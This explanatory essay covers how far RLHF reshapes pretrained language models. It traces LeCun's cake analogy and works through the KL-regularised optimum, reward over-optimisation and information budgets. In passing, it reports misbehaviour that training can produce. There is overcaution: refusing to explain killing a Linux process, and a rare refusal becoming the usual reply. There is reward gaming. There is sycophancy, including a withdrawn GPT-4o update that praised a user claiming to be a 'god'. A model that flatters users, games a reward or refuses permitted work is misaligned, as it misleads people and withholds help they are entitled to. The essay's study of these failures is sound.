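# How much RLHF changes a pretrained language model, and why it is called the cherry on the cake

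## What RLHF adds to a pretrained model, and where the cake comparison comes from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, a second model learns from those comparisons to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Developers apply RLHF after pretraining, a much longer stage in which the language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. OpenAI used RLHF for InstructGPT in 2022 and for ChatGPT later that year, and it became a standard part of making a chatbot.

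People disagree about how much RLHF changes a pretrained model, and they often cite a comparison made by Yann LeCun, who headed AI research at Facebook and later shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks. LeCun compared learning to a cake with reinforcement learning as the cherry, but he was not talking about RLHF. People now use the phrase to mean that RLHF is a small addition to what pretraining has built, and sometimes that it is only decoration.

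### From a text predictor to an assistant

Pretraining produces a base model, which only assigns probabilities to the next token. Repeating that step produces text. A good base model has a lot of knowledge about language and the world, because predicting well across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code requires it. But it hasn't been trained to answer people. Given a question, it may produce an answer or five more similar questions, since either could plausibly come next on a web page.

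In *Lecture 1* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert shows the difference with a single prompt: "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Meta's base model, Llama 3.1 405B, completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with Jeb Bush as governor of Florida and John McCain as a senator from Arizona. The Allen Institute for AI trained that base model further to make Tülu 3 405B, which gives the name in a full sentence, adds the dates of Bush's two terms and stops.

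Both models could produce the fact, but the further training changed how the model presented it. The first output is a stretch of text that happens to contain the answer, while the second is a reply to a person. This is consistent with the view that later training only rearranges what the model learned in pretraining. But this was one easy prompt about a fact that appears all over the web, so we can't infer from it whether the two models would differ on a hard problem, a dangerous request or a question of opinion. The difference between the two kinds of model has also become less sharp because, as Lambert notes, better data mixtures and an intermediate "midtraining" stage have made base models more flexible.

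The classic way to get from one to the other is a three-step recipe that InstructGPT made standard. The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good answers to example prompts and the model learns to imitate them token by token. This is still next-token prediction, but on a much narrower kind of text.

The next step is to train a separate model, called the reward model, to score answers. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and from many such choices the model learns to give preferred answers higher scores. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. The annotator picks the answer that explains that the atmosphere scatters shorter, blue wavelengths more than longer ones. The rejected answer mentions light and "the atmosphere and stuff" and concludes that it is basically just physics.

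Reinforcement learning is the final step. The language model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this. A penalty on KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, keeps the model close to the version that SFT produced.

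RLHF is useful after SFT partly because judging an answer is easier than writing one. Most people can tell which of two poems is better, but few can write a masterpiece for a model to imitate. RLHF also scores whole answers and pushes the model away from bad ones, while SFT shows it only good answers, one token at a time. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets a similar effect by training directly on the preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model. Researchers group RLHF and DPO under preference optimisation. Lambert says that much of the feedback now comes from AI models, despite the "human" in RLHF's name.

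### RLHF is one part of post-training

Post-training is everything that happens after pretraining, and RLHF is one part of it. Many recent recipes add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward comes from an automatic check instead of human preferences. A program compares the model's final answer to a math problem with the known answer, or runs tests on its code. The table follows Lambert's account of what each stage contributes.

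| Stage | What the model learns from | What it mainly adds |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The next token in a very large body of text | World knowledge, fluency, broad capabilities |
| SFT | Example prompts with good answers | The question-and-answer format |
| RLHF | Scores from a reward model that stands in for people's preferences | Richer and more flexible answers, shaped as wholes |
| RLVR | Automatic checks of correctness | Skill on checkable questions, which can carry over to longer tasks |

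RLHF and RLVR can use the same algorithms, which is one reason people confuse them, but they fail in different ways. RLHF trains the language model against a reward model that approximates what people want, and if training goes on too long, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. RLVR uses an exact check instead, which mostly closes this gap between score and quality. The harder question for RLVR is whether skill at checkable problems carries over to other tasks.

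Many people in the field use "RLHF-tuned" to mean "post-trained". Lambert, who is careful about the stages elsewhere, does this too when he introduces the Tülu example with the phrase "post-trained (or RLHF-tuned) models". But Tülu 3 went through SFT, preference tuning and RLVR, and its tidy answer about President Bush is the result of all three. If SFT teaches the question-and-answer format, as stated in the table, then SFT alone might have produced something close to that answer. Likewise, comparing any base model with a finished chatbot measures the effect of all of post-training, and RLHF could account for most of the difference or very little of it.

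That share has also changed over time. According to Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, simple SFT and attempts to reproduce RLHF dominated 2023, DPO took over among open models in 2024, and RLVR and more complicated recipes arrived in 2025. Lambert writes that human preferences "haven't gone away", but that work on them now moves more slowly and outside the industry's main focus. A claim about how much "RL" changes a model may therefore refer to quite different training depending on when it was made.

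### Where the cake comes from

Most accounts trace the comparison to LeCun's December 2016 talk at NIPS, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) gives the wording from that talk. The bulk of the cake is unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. The icing is supervised learning, which learns from examples that people have labelled. The cherry is reinforcement learning, where a machine learns by trial, error and reward.

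The image is at least ten months older than that. LeCun's *L'apprentissage Profond* (2016), the slides for an inaugural lecture at the Collège de France on 4 February, already includes the cake, the icing and the cherry.

The comparison reached the press in March, when AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Someone wrote on the technology site Slashdot that true AI would need no more big breakthroughs. LeCun called this "completely, utterly, ridiculously wrong", as Information Age reported in *DeepMind’s AlphaGo victory not true AI, says Facebook’s AI chief*. Using the cake comparison, he wrote that researchers could make the icing and the cherry, but "we don't know how to make the ..."

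LeCun made the comparison in 2016 to complain about a missing ingredient. AlphaGo had shown what reinforcement learning could do in a game, but he argued that this kind of success did not address the main problem. His evidence came from babies, video prediction and game-playing programs, not language models. Nobody had yet trained a language model with RLHF; Lambert's history dates the first case to 2019. LeCun made the cherry small because a reward carries little information. It is a single number that arrives once in a while, whereas a machine predicting video has to get a whole picture right. In *A Path to AI*, a set of slides from January 2017, he followed the cake with a slide headed "Not a jab at RL". There he noted that his own laboratory worked on reinforcement learning, but added that the common trial-and-error kind didn't really work outside games.

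Reinforcement learning researchers took it as a jab anyway. According to Synced, people at DeepMind responded with a picture of a cake covered in cherries, which Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley showed at NIPS in 2017. The joke's serious point was that LeCun had assumed a sparse reward, and a designer can make rewards less sparse. Abbeel's example was Hindsight Experience Replay, which treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt at whatever it did achieve, so the agent can learn from every trial. In the NeurIPS tutorial *Unsupervised Deep Learning*, Graves and Ranzato (2018) accepted LeCun's reasoning about information but still included a slide headed "Sparse Rewards? More Cherries!" They pointed to game-playing agents that take on extra prediction and control tasks alongside the main reward.

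The reply partly applies to RLHF. A reward model can score any answer the language model produces, as often as the developer likes, so the reward no longer arrives "once in a while". But the reward is still one number for a whole answer, and it depends on a limited set of human comparisons.

In February 2019, LeCun replaced unsupervised learning in the cake comparison with self-supervised learning, in which part of the input is hidden and the machine is trained to predict it, so the labels come from the data itself. *Energy-Based Approaches To Representation Learning* (LeCun, 2019) gives the October version, with self-supervised learning as the sponge and "pure" reinforcement learning as the cherry. By then, LeCun rated filling in missing words as working "great" and the same method for images as "so-so". In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he says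 he was surprised that such a simple form of prediction worked so well for text, having spent a decade trying to do it with video.

### Carrying the cake over to language models

The 2019 cake fits language models almost unchanged, because next-token prediction is self-supervised learning. In *OpenAI's Reinforcement Finetuning and RL for the masses* (Interconnects, December 2024), Lambert matched each part of the cake to a stage of training. Pretraining on internet text is the cake, especially when measured by computing power. SFT, which narrows the model to following instructions, is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry. Lambert called the analogy "now largely complete".

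The cherry in that post, however, is mostly RLVR, or something very close to it, rather than RLHF. Lambert was writing about a new OpenAI service that let customers train a model on their own problems by supplying prompts, correct answers and a grader to compare the two. He notes that "the human feedback piece is not always necessary". The post is therefore poor evidence that RLHF's contribution is small.

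In the same piece, Lambert asked whether reinforcement learning could become more than the cherry on top, and thought it might already be doing better than LeCun had predicted. He was responding to o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before answering. Lambert and others believed o1 was mainly the product of large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

A year later Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that companies were using more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. He based this on "what people say on Twitter", according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), so the claim is hearsay, though he is well placed to judge it. He added that reinforcement learning yields relatively little learning for the computing power it consumes. If both remarks are right, reinforcement learning can use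 more computing power than pretraining and still be the cherry in LeCun's sense. The growth would be in RLVR, so neither remark is much evidence about RLHF.

### Three claims in one phrase

People who call RLHF the cherry on the cake may mean that it is added on top of a pretrained model, that it is a small addition, or that little would be lost without it. They often switch between these meanings.

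RLHF comes late in training, but not always last. The reinforcement learning step is the final one in the InstructGPT recipe, while in Tülu 3 an RLVR stage follows the preference tuning. This order doesn't show how much RLHF changes the model, because the last step in making something can be minor or can decide whether the thing is usable.

The claim that RLHF is small could mean that it uses little data or computing power, that its training signal contains little information, or that it makes little difference to the model's weights or to what the model writes. LeCun's argument was about the information in the signal, but a little information can have a large effect. For example, a rule to refuse a certain kind of request takes very few bits to state, yet it changes the reply for everyone who makes such a request. A small figure on one of these measures therefore doesn't guarantee a small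 figure on the others, and each needs its own evidence.

LeCun's slides don't support the strongest claim, that RLHF is cosmetic. He gave human feedback an important role before anyone had applied it to a language model. In the same Collège de France lecture that included the cherry comparison, he proposed aligning machines with human values by building in a drive "to crave positive feedback from trusted human trainers". His 2017 slides went further and proposed an objective that the machine would partly learn from its trainers, which is close to a reward model.

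LeCun was more direct in March 2024, when he was asked on the Lex Fridman Podcast why RLHF had such a transformational effect on language models (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He agreed about the effect and credited it to the human feedback, adding that some of this feedback is "just purely supervised". His answer attributes part of the effect to SFT and leaves open how much came from reinforcement learning. In his later conversation with Manyika, he complains that experts can write model answers only for common questions, and that a system that looked brilliant can turn stupid on rare ones.

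The cosmetic reading comes from a different source, which researchers came to call the superficial alignment hypothesis: the claim that knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches a style and format. Lambert recalls that RLHF had a reputation for contributing little to the final model, and that some people described fine-tuning as "just style transfer". He thinks the base model limits what the final model can do, and that post-training is needed to reach that limit. He calls this elicitation, which means getting a model to reliably show an ability that it had but rarely used. His example is OLMoE, an open model family whose makers kept the same base and updated only the post-training. Lambert agrees with the superficial view about where abilities come from, but disagrees about how much work is left after pretraining. A user who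 could never get an ability out of the base model may not care much whether it came from pretraining or post-training.

There is some reason to doubt that the changes stop at style. Lambert lists ways that preference training tends to go wrong. One is long-windedness, which is a matter of style, but others affect what the model tells people. A model may tell users what they want to hear even when that is false, or refuse to explain how to "kill" a Linux process because the word sounds violent. Measuring these effects, and finding out whether RLHF or SFT causes them, would require comparing the same model just before and just after preference training.

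## What the mathematics of RLHF says about how far a model can move

The mathematics of RLHF limits how far a model can move, but only loosely. The training objective penalises moving away from the starting model, and its exact solution multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends on the answer's reward. Under this solution, RLHF only reweights answers that the model could already give, which seems to support the view that it is superficial. But the factor can be very large, so a very rare answer can become common.

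### From rankings to a reward model

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) collected comparisons for InstructGPT by asking labellers to rank four to nine answers to the same prompt. This is faster than collecting pairs one at a time, since a ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. To build the reward model, they removed the layer that produces words from an SFT model and trained the model to output a single number.

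The training relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores.

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here r is the score, or reward. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives the better answer about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average of this loss over all the pairs:

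loss = −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The loss is about 0.05 when the preferred answer scores 3 points higher than the other, 0.69 when the two scores are equal, and 3.05 when the preferred answer scores 3 points lower. Most of the correction therefore comes from pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order.

RLHF depends only on the differences between answers' scores. If both answers in every pair share some property, the comparisons don't show whether people like it, so RLHF gets no signal to change it. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found this with political stances. Standard preference datasets paired answers that took nearly the same stance on subjects such as immigration, and training on them barely moved the models' stances. Training on pairs built to contrast clearly did move them. A small effect in one experiment may therefore come from the data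 rather than the method.

### What PPO maximises

The last step adjusts the language model. Let p₀(y) be the SFT model's probability of giving answer y to a prompt, and p(y) the probability under the model in training. RLHF tries to make this quantity as large as possible, averaged over prompts:

average reward − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

The KL divergence is the average of ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) over the answers that the new model writes. It is zero if nothing has changed, and its unit is the nat because it uses natural logarithms. The coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat, so with β = 1, moving another nat away improves the training objective only if it raises the average reward by more than 1. The penalty measures distance from the SFT model, not the base model, so it doesn't count the changes made by SFT.

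PPO pursues this goal by trial and error. The reward model scores each answer, and PPO subtracts a penalty at each token for departing from the SFT model. It then raises the probability of the tokens in answers that did better than expected and lowers it for those in answers that did worse. Another network, which starts as a copy of the reward model, estimates the expected reward. PPO also restrains how far the model moves in a single update.

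This training lowered InstructGPT's scores on some standard language tests, so Ouyang and colleagues made a variant called PPO-ptx, with an extra term:

average reward − β × KL(p ‖ p₀) + γ × average log-probability of pretraining text

The extra term favours models that still predict ordinary text well. Plain PPO sets γ = 0. "InstructGPT" normally refers to the PPO-ptx models, which the exact solution describes only approximately because it assumes γ = 0.

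The KL penalty is useful because average reward alone is highest when a model always gives the single top-scoring answer, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Asked for a story, a model that maximized average reward would write the same one every time. Even a perfect reward model wouldn't prevent this, because variety doesn't raise average reward.

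### The exact solution

With the penalty in place, a few lines of algebra give the best possible model. Korbak and colleagues include a proof, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) has a compact version. For a single prompt, the first step is to put the reward and the penalty under one average, taken over the new model's answers:

average of [r(y) − β ln(p(y)/p₀(y))] = −β × average of ln[p(y) / (p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β))]

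The product p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) isn't yet a probability distribution, because it doesn't add up to 1 over all the answers. Dividing it by its total, Z, gives a proper distribution, q. The objective then becomes:

−β × KL(p ‖ q) + β ln Z

Training can't affect Z, which depends only on the starting model, the rewards and β. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore highest when p equals q:

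p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The new probability of an answer is its old probability times exp(reward/β), divided by a normalising constant. An answer whose probability was exactly zero therefore stays at zero. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert calls the new distribution the "reward-tilted reference".

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence and the trained model as the posterior. This helps explain why RLHF can keep a model fluent, since nonsense that was improbable before training stays improbable unless the reward model scores it highly. But Bayes' rule allows updates of any size. A strong penalty keeps the update small, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes, while a weak one lets the evidence outweigh the prior.

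When we compare two answers, Z cancels, so RLHF multiplies the odds of the first over the second by exp(reward gap/β). With β = 1, that factor equals the odds that people prefer the first answer to the second. If they prefer it 95% of the time, or about 20 to 1, RLHF makes it about 20 times more likely relative to the second. Halving β squares the factor, to about 400.

DPO uses the same identity to do without the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged it to give the reward in terms of the two language models:

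r(y) = β ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) + β ln Z

Z is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute for a real model. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the gap between two rewards, and Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels again. Putting this expression into the reward model's loss leaves a loss that contains nothing but the language model and its starting version:

loss = −ln σ(β ln[p(preferred)/p₀(preferred)] − β ln[p(rejected)/p₀(rejected)])

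Lowering this loss makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, with most weight on the pairs the model ranks wrongly. Training needs no fresh samples from the language model. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO on summaries and single-turn dialogue. If people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the same reweighted model is optimal for both methods, so any limit on reweighting applies to both.

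### A worked example

Suppose a model has only three possible answers to a prompt. It usually gives answer A, sometimes B and very rarely C, but the reward model scores C highest.

| | Reward | Starting probability | Optimum with β = 1 | Optimum with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Answer B | 1 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Answer C | 3 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| KL from the start | | 0 | 0.43 nats | 2.5 nats |

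With β = 1, the three factors are 1, 2.72 and 20.1. Multiplying them by the starting probabilities gives 0.70, 0.76 and 0.40, which sum to 1.86. Dividing each by that total gives the new probabilities. With β = 0.5, the factors are 1, 7.39 and 403, and C's share rises to about three quarters.

Training has added no new answers, since the model could already give all three. But the probability of C has risen from one in fifty to about three in four. If C is a refusal, a model that nearly always answered now mostly declines. With β = 10, the probabilities would hardly change, to 0.68, 0.30 and 0.03. All of these results are reweightings, so a reweighting can be a small change or a large one.

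### How large a reweighting can be

If RLHF makes a rare answer almost certain, the KL divergence is about −ln p₀ nats, where p₀ is the answer's original probability. That is 3.9 nats for answer C, 13.8 for a one-in-a-million answer and 20.7 for a one-in-a-billion answer, so a thousandfold drop in p₀ adds only 6.9 nats. The formula also works for a whole class of answers, such as refusals, if p₀ is their combined probability.

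The rule that a zero probability stays at zero matters little in practice, because a language model normally gives every token, and so almost every text, at least a tiny probability. There is no sharp boundary between what the model "has" and what it lacks, though an answer can be so improbable that no realistic reward would make it common.

Small changes to each token's probability also add up over a long answer. If training makes every token of a particular 500-token answer 2% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 20,000 times more likely. KL divergence accumulates in the same way. If a model chooses evenly between two words at each step and RLHF shifts the choice to 60–40, the divergence is only 0.02 nats per token, which could look negligible in a word-by-word comparison, but it comes to 10 nats over 500 tokens.

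Best-of-n sampling, an alternative to reinforcement learning, gives a sense of how far 10 nats can move a model. The model writes n answers, and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calculates the KL divergence of this method from the starting model as ln n − (n − 1)/n. By that formula, 10 nats corresponds to picking the best of about 60,000 answers.

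However, that comparison doesn't give a general way to convert nats into changes in behaviour. In these experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for similar gains, about ten times as much according to Lambert's *Lecture 9*. Gao and colleagues explain that some changes to a model add to the KL divergence without affecting the reward, while "extremely small but well targeted perturbations" can substantially change what it does. The KL figure is therefore weak evidence of how much RLHF did to a model, or of whether it did anything useful.

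A rare answer may be hard to find even if the model would have to move only a few nats to favor it. Training can only reinforce an answer that turns up in the model's samples, and a one-in-a-million answer turns up about once in a million samples. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a version of this for a simplified class of models. Any algorithm that learns by sampling needs a number of samples that grows in proportion to how rarely the starting model gives the best answers, up to a ceiling that depends on β and the range of rewards. A better algorithm can need fewer reward labels, but it can't avoid the computation required to draw these samples.

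Foster's result is a better argument for the importance of pretraining than the closed-form solution is. The closed-form solution allows RLHF to make almost any rare answer common, but Foster's result implies that training will often never sample that answer. This is the worst case, though. If the reward model gives partial credit, training can reach a rare answer through intermediate ones, each of which becomes common enough to lead to the next.

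### Reward over-optimisation

Real training doesn't reach the exact solution. Korbak and colleagues note that the model's weights may be unable to represent the ideal distribution, and training explores only a small sample of the possible answers. Developers also stop early. The first team to apply RLHF to a language model effectively decided how far the model would move. According to Lambert, they chose a target KL divergence and used a controller that raised β when the model went past the target and lowered it when the model fell short.

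Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty had about the same effect on true quality as stopping early, though they warn this could depend on their training settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* also concludes that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping at a chosen KL divergence. So the β in a published recipe doesn't show how much RLHF changed the model, because the length of training matters too. Some recent recipes have no penalty. Lambert cites the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, and links the trend to tool-using agents and to RLVR, whose exact checks are harder to exploit. Without the penalty, the exact solution no longer applies, but reinforcement learning still tends to find solutions close to the starting model because it learns from the model's own samples.

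In RLHF, developers stop early mainly because the reward model is only an estimate of what people want. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the preferred answer about 72% of the time for labellers whose choices were in the training data, and about 70% of the time for labellers whose choices were not. Optimising a language model hard against such an estimate raises its scores while making its answers worse, which researchers call reward over-optimisation. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimised model scores well on new prompts too, but the scores no longer track quality.

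Measuring this with people would be expensive, so Gao and colleagues let a reward model of 6 billion parameters play the part of human judgement. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the small reward models and scored the results with the large one. The small models' scores kept climbing, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, the true gain followed this curve:

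true gain = d × (a − b ln d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b depend on the reward model, and larger reward models delayed the fall and made it gentler. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The smaller gain is some evidence that RLHF matters less as the starting model improves, though it comes from two model sizes and an artificial judge.

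DPO also has this problem, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve describes how quality rises and then falls under DPO and related methods, with GPT-4 judging quality instead of people. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the rise and fall.

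How far a model can usefully move also depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the task as picking the best of many answers whose true rewards follow a bell curve. In their model, the largest gain grows with the square root of the smaller of the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A model that moves 10 nats can gain at most about 4.5 standard deviations of reward, and only with enough comparisons.

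The experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model as the judge. The square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons rises by only about 40% over that range, and it fitted the results far better than a straight line or a plain square root. In several tests it was hardly distinguishable from the logarithm itself. The experiments reweighted or selected answers that a fixed model had already written, so they don't show that PPO would achieve the same gains. Still, the theory suggests a useful KL budget of at most about 13 nats for 300,000 comparisons, which is enough to make a one-in-300,000 answer the usual one.

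The exponential factor that promotes good answers can also promote a reward model's mistakes. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) analyses a model that seldom gives bad answers and a reward model that wrongly prefers them. Suppose that 1% of the answers are bad and the reward model scores them 1 point above the good ones. Someone checking its scores on 100 answers from the starting model would expect to find one mistake, so the reward model would look accurate. Yet optimising against it with β = 0.2 multiplies the odds of a bad answer by exp(5), or about 148, so bad answers make up 60% of the optimised model's output.

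Dandapanthula and colleagues also tried to repair flawed judges before optimising against them, in two experiments, one on clinical notes and one on sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Expert labels on the starting model's typical answers did not fix the problem, but labels on a sample weighted towards answers that optimisation might promote reduced it.

OpenAI ran into over-optimisation with a model that millions of people used. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that praised users for almost anything, and withdrew it three days later. When one user claimed to feel like both a "god" and a "prophet", the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful." According to OpenAI's account, which Lambert draws on, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had overpowered the main rewards during reinforcement learning. The update did well on OpenAI's standard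 tests, and people who tried both versions preferred it. Expert testers said it "felt off", but OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

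## Counting compute, data and information

RLHF looks small by almost any measure of its inputs. InstructGPT's post-training took less than 2% as much compute as its pretraining, and the human rankings used to train its reward model held at most about 76 kilobytes of information. These figures are good evidence that RLHF taught the model few new facts, but poor evidence about how much its behaviour changed, because a little information can affect every answer. Post-training no longer takes a small share of the compute for some recent models, but most of that growth comes from RLVR.

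### What InstructGPT's training cost

Ouyang and colleagues measure compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a quadrillion arithmetic operations per second for a day. Pretraining GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter base model, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. SFT took 4.9, and the PPO-ptx version of RLHF took 60. Together, SFT and RLHF used 1.8% as much compute as pretraining.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the public announcement of InstructGPT, argues that the training procedure had a limited ability to teach the model anything new because it used "less than 2% of the compute and data" of pretraining. In an early statement of the elicitation view, OpenAI suggested thinking of the procedure as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to bring out with prompts.

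Ouyang and colleagues used the same figures to argue that RLHF achieved a lot for so little compute. It had made the model more helpful to customers than a hundredfold increase in size had, so they thought more work on alignment would be a better use of resources than training larger models. Both conclusions can be true, because we can't infer a training stage's effect from the compute it used. RLHF's share of the compute also depends on the size of pretraining. If OpenAI had pretrained GPT-3 on ten times as much text and then applied the same RLHF, that share would have fallen to a tenth of its value, whatever RLHF did to the model.

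The figure of 60 petaflop/s-days also overstates the reinforcement learning, because it includes PPO-ptx's extra pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues used eight pretraining examples for each of the 256,000 answers the model wrote during training. If each example filled the model's context of about 2,000 tokens, the extra text was 4.1 billion tokens long. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days of pretraining covered about 300 billion tokens, so 4.1 billion would take about 50 petaflop/s-days. On that assumption, the reinforcement learning itself took about 10, or 0.3% of pretraining. Labellers liked the models about equally well with and without the extra text, so the reinforcement learning seems to have produced most of the improvement they noticed.

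The "2% of the data" is harder to interpret. The labellers' demonstrations for SFT averaged 38 tokens on contractors' prompts and 88 on customers' prompts. That makes about 560,000 tokens in the training set, or 0.0002% of the 300 billion used in pretraining. The share comes close to 2% only if we count the pretraining text mixed into PPO-ptx, which brings it to about 1.4%. People contributed thousands of times less data specifically for this training than OpenAI's figure suggests.

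### Bits per example

LeCun's argument for the small cherry was about information rather than compute. His 2017 slides start from the claim that the number of examples a large learning machine needs depends on how much information it has to predict from each one. He quotes a version of the argument by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and a person lives for about 10⁹ seconds, so learning would need about 10⁵ constraints per second to set all the synapses. Only the senses supply that many, since rewards and other people's corrections come far too rarely.

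LeCun then puts rough numbers on the parts of the cake:

- Reinforcement learning, the cherry, provides a few bits for some samples.
- Supervised learning, the icing, provides 10 to 10,000 bits per sample.
- Prediction, the cake itself, provides millions of bits per sample.

The last figure is for predicting video frames. LeCun adds that "these are unreliable bits", a caveat that people rarely repeat with the cake.

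This argument applies to setting a network's parameters from scratch, and it explains why nobody could build a language model with RLHF alone. But RLHF starts from a pretrained network, so it doesn't have to constrain every parameter again. We can therefore infer much less from the argument about how far RLHF can change an existing model's behaviour.

The numbers for text differ from those for video. The philosopher Toby Ord works them out per token in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A model that has learned how common each token is has about 11 bits left to learn, and one that can also use the preceding text has about 3. Ord takes 3 bits per token as typical for most of pretraining. As a rough check, he estimates that GPT-4's weights had about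 3 bits of storage for each token of training data.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks gives a model far less information per token. If the reward is pass or fail, it carries at most 1 bit, however long the answer. For reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, Ord assumes at least 10,000 tokens per attempt, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For the longest tasks that models could do in 2025, he guesses a million tokens per attempt, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token.

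Even 1 bit is a best case. A pass-or-fail result is most informative when the model succeeds half the time, because then the outcome is hardest to guess. If the model's chance of success is p, the average information in bits is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This gives 1 bit at a 50% success rate, 0.08 bits at 1% and 0.01 bits at 0.1%. Being shown a correct answer provides more information the less likely the model was to produce it, so an answer it had a 1% chance of producing provides 6.6 bits. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on tasks the model already gets right fairly often, and pretraining has to get it to that point.

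*LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, counts the information in whole training runs. The company trained a Llama model on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which provides at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, learned from 5.3 million attempts, which provide at most about 0.7 megabytes. The company reasoned that so little information should fit into a very small number of added parameters, and its experiments supported this.

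These calculations are about RLVR, and the most extreme ratios don't apply to RLHF. InstructGPT's answers were at most 1,000 tokens long. At 1 bit per answer, a 1,000-token answer provides 0.001 bits per token, and a 100-token answer 0.01. That is 300 to 3,000 times less than pretraining provides, rather than a million times less. A reward model also gives a graded score instead of a pass or fail, so each score could carry more than 1 bit.

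Developers can raise the number of bits in other ways too. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, trains its models on attempts that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes the final reward as a noisy signal for where an attempt went wrong. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist and then recovers, that one mistake among hundreds of calls hardly affects the reward. So Cursor inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model to give the same token probabilities without the hint as it gives with it. This produces a signal for each token in that part of the attempt. Cursor also used this method to improve the model's coding style and communication. The "few bits" in LeCun's cherry are therefore a feature of one common way of doing reinforcement learning, not of every way.

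### How much information the rankings could hold

For RLHF, the number of human judgements matters more than the number of rewards. InstructGPT's reward model scored 256,000 answers during PPO, but those scores couldn't contain more information about the labellers' preferences than the reward model had learned from their rankings. We can calculate an upper limit on the information in those rankings.

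The reward model's training set had about 33,000 prompts, each with between four and nine answers for a labeller to rank. There are K! ways to put K answers in order, so one ranking carries at most log₂(K!) bits:

- With four answers there are 24 orders, so a ranking carries at most 4.6 bits. Over 33,000 prompts that makes 151,000 bits, or 19 kilobytes.
- With nine answers there are 362,880 orders, so a ranking carries at most 18.5 bits. Over 33,000 prompts that makes 609,000 bits, or 76 kilobytes.

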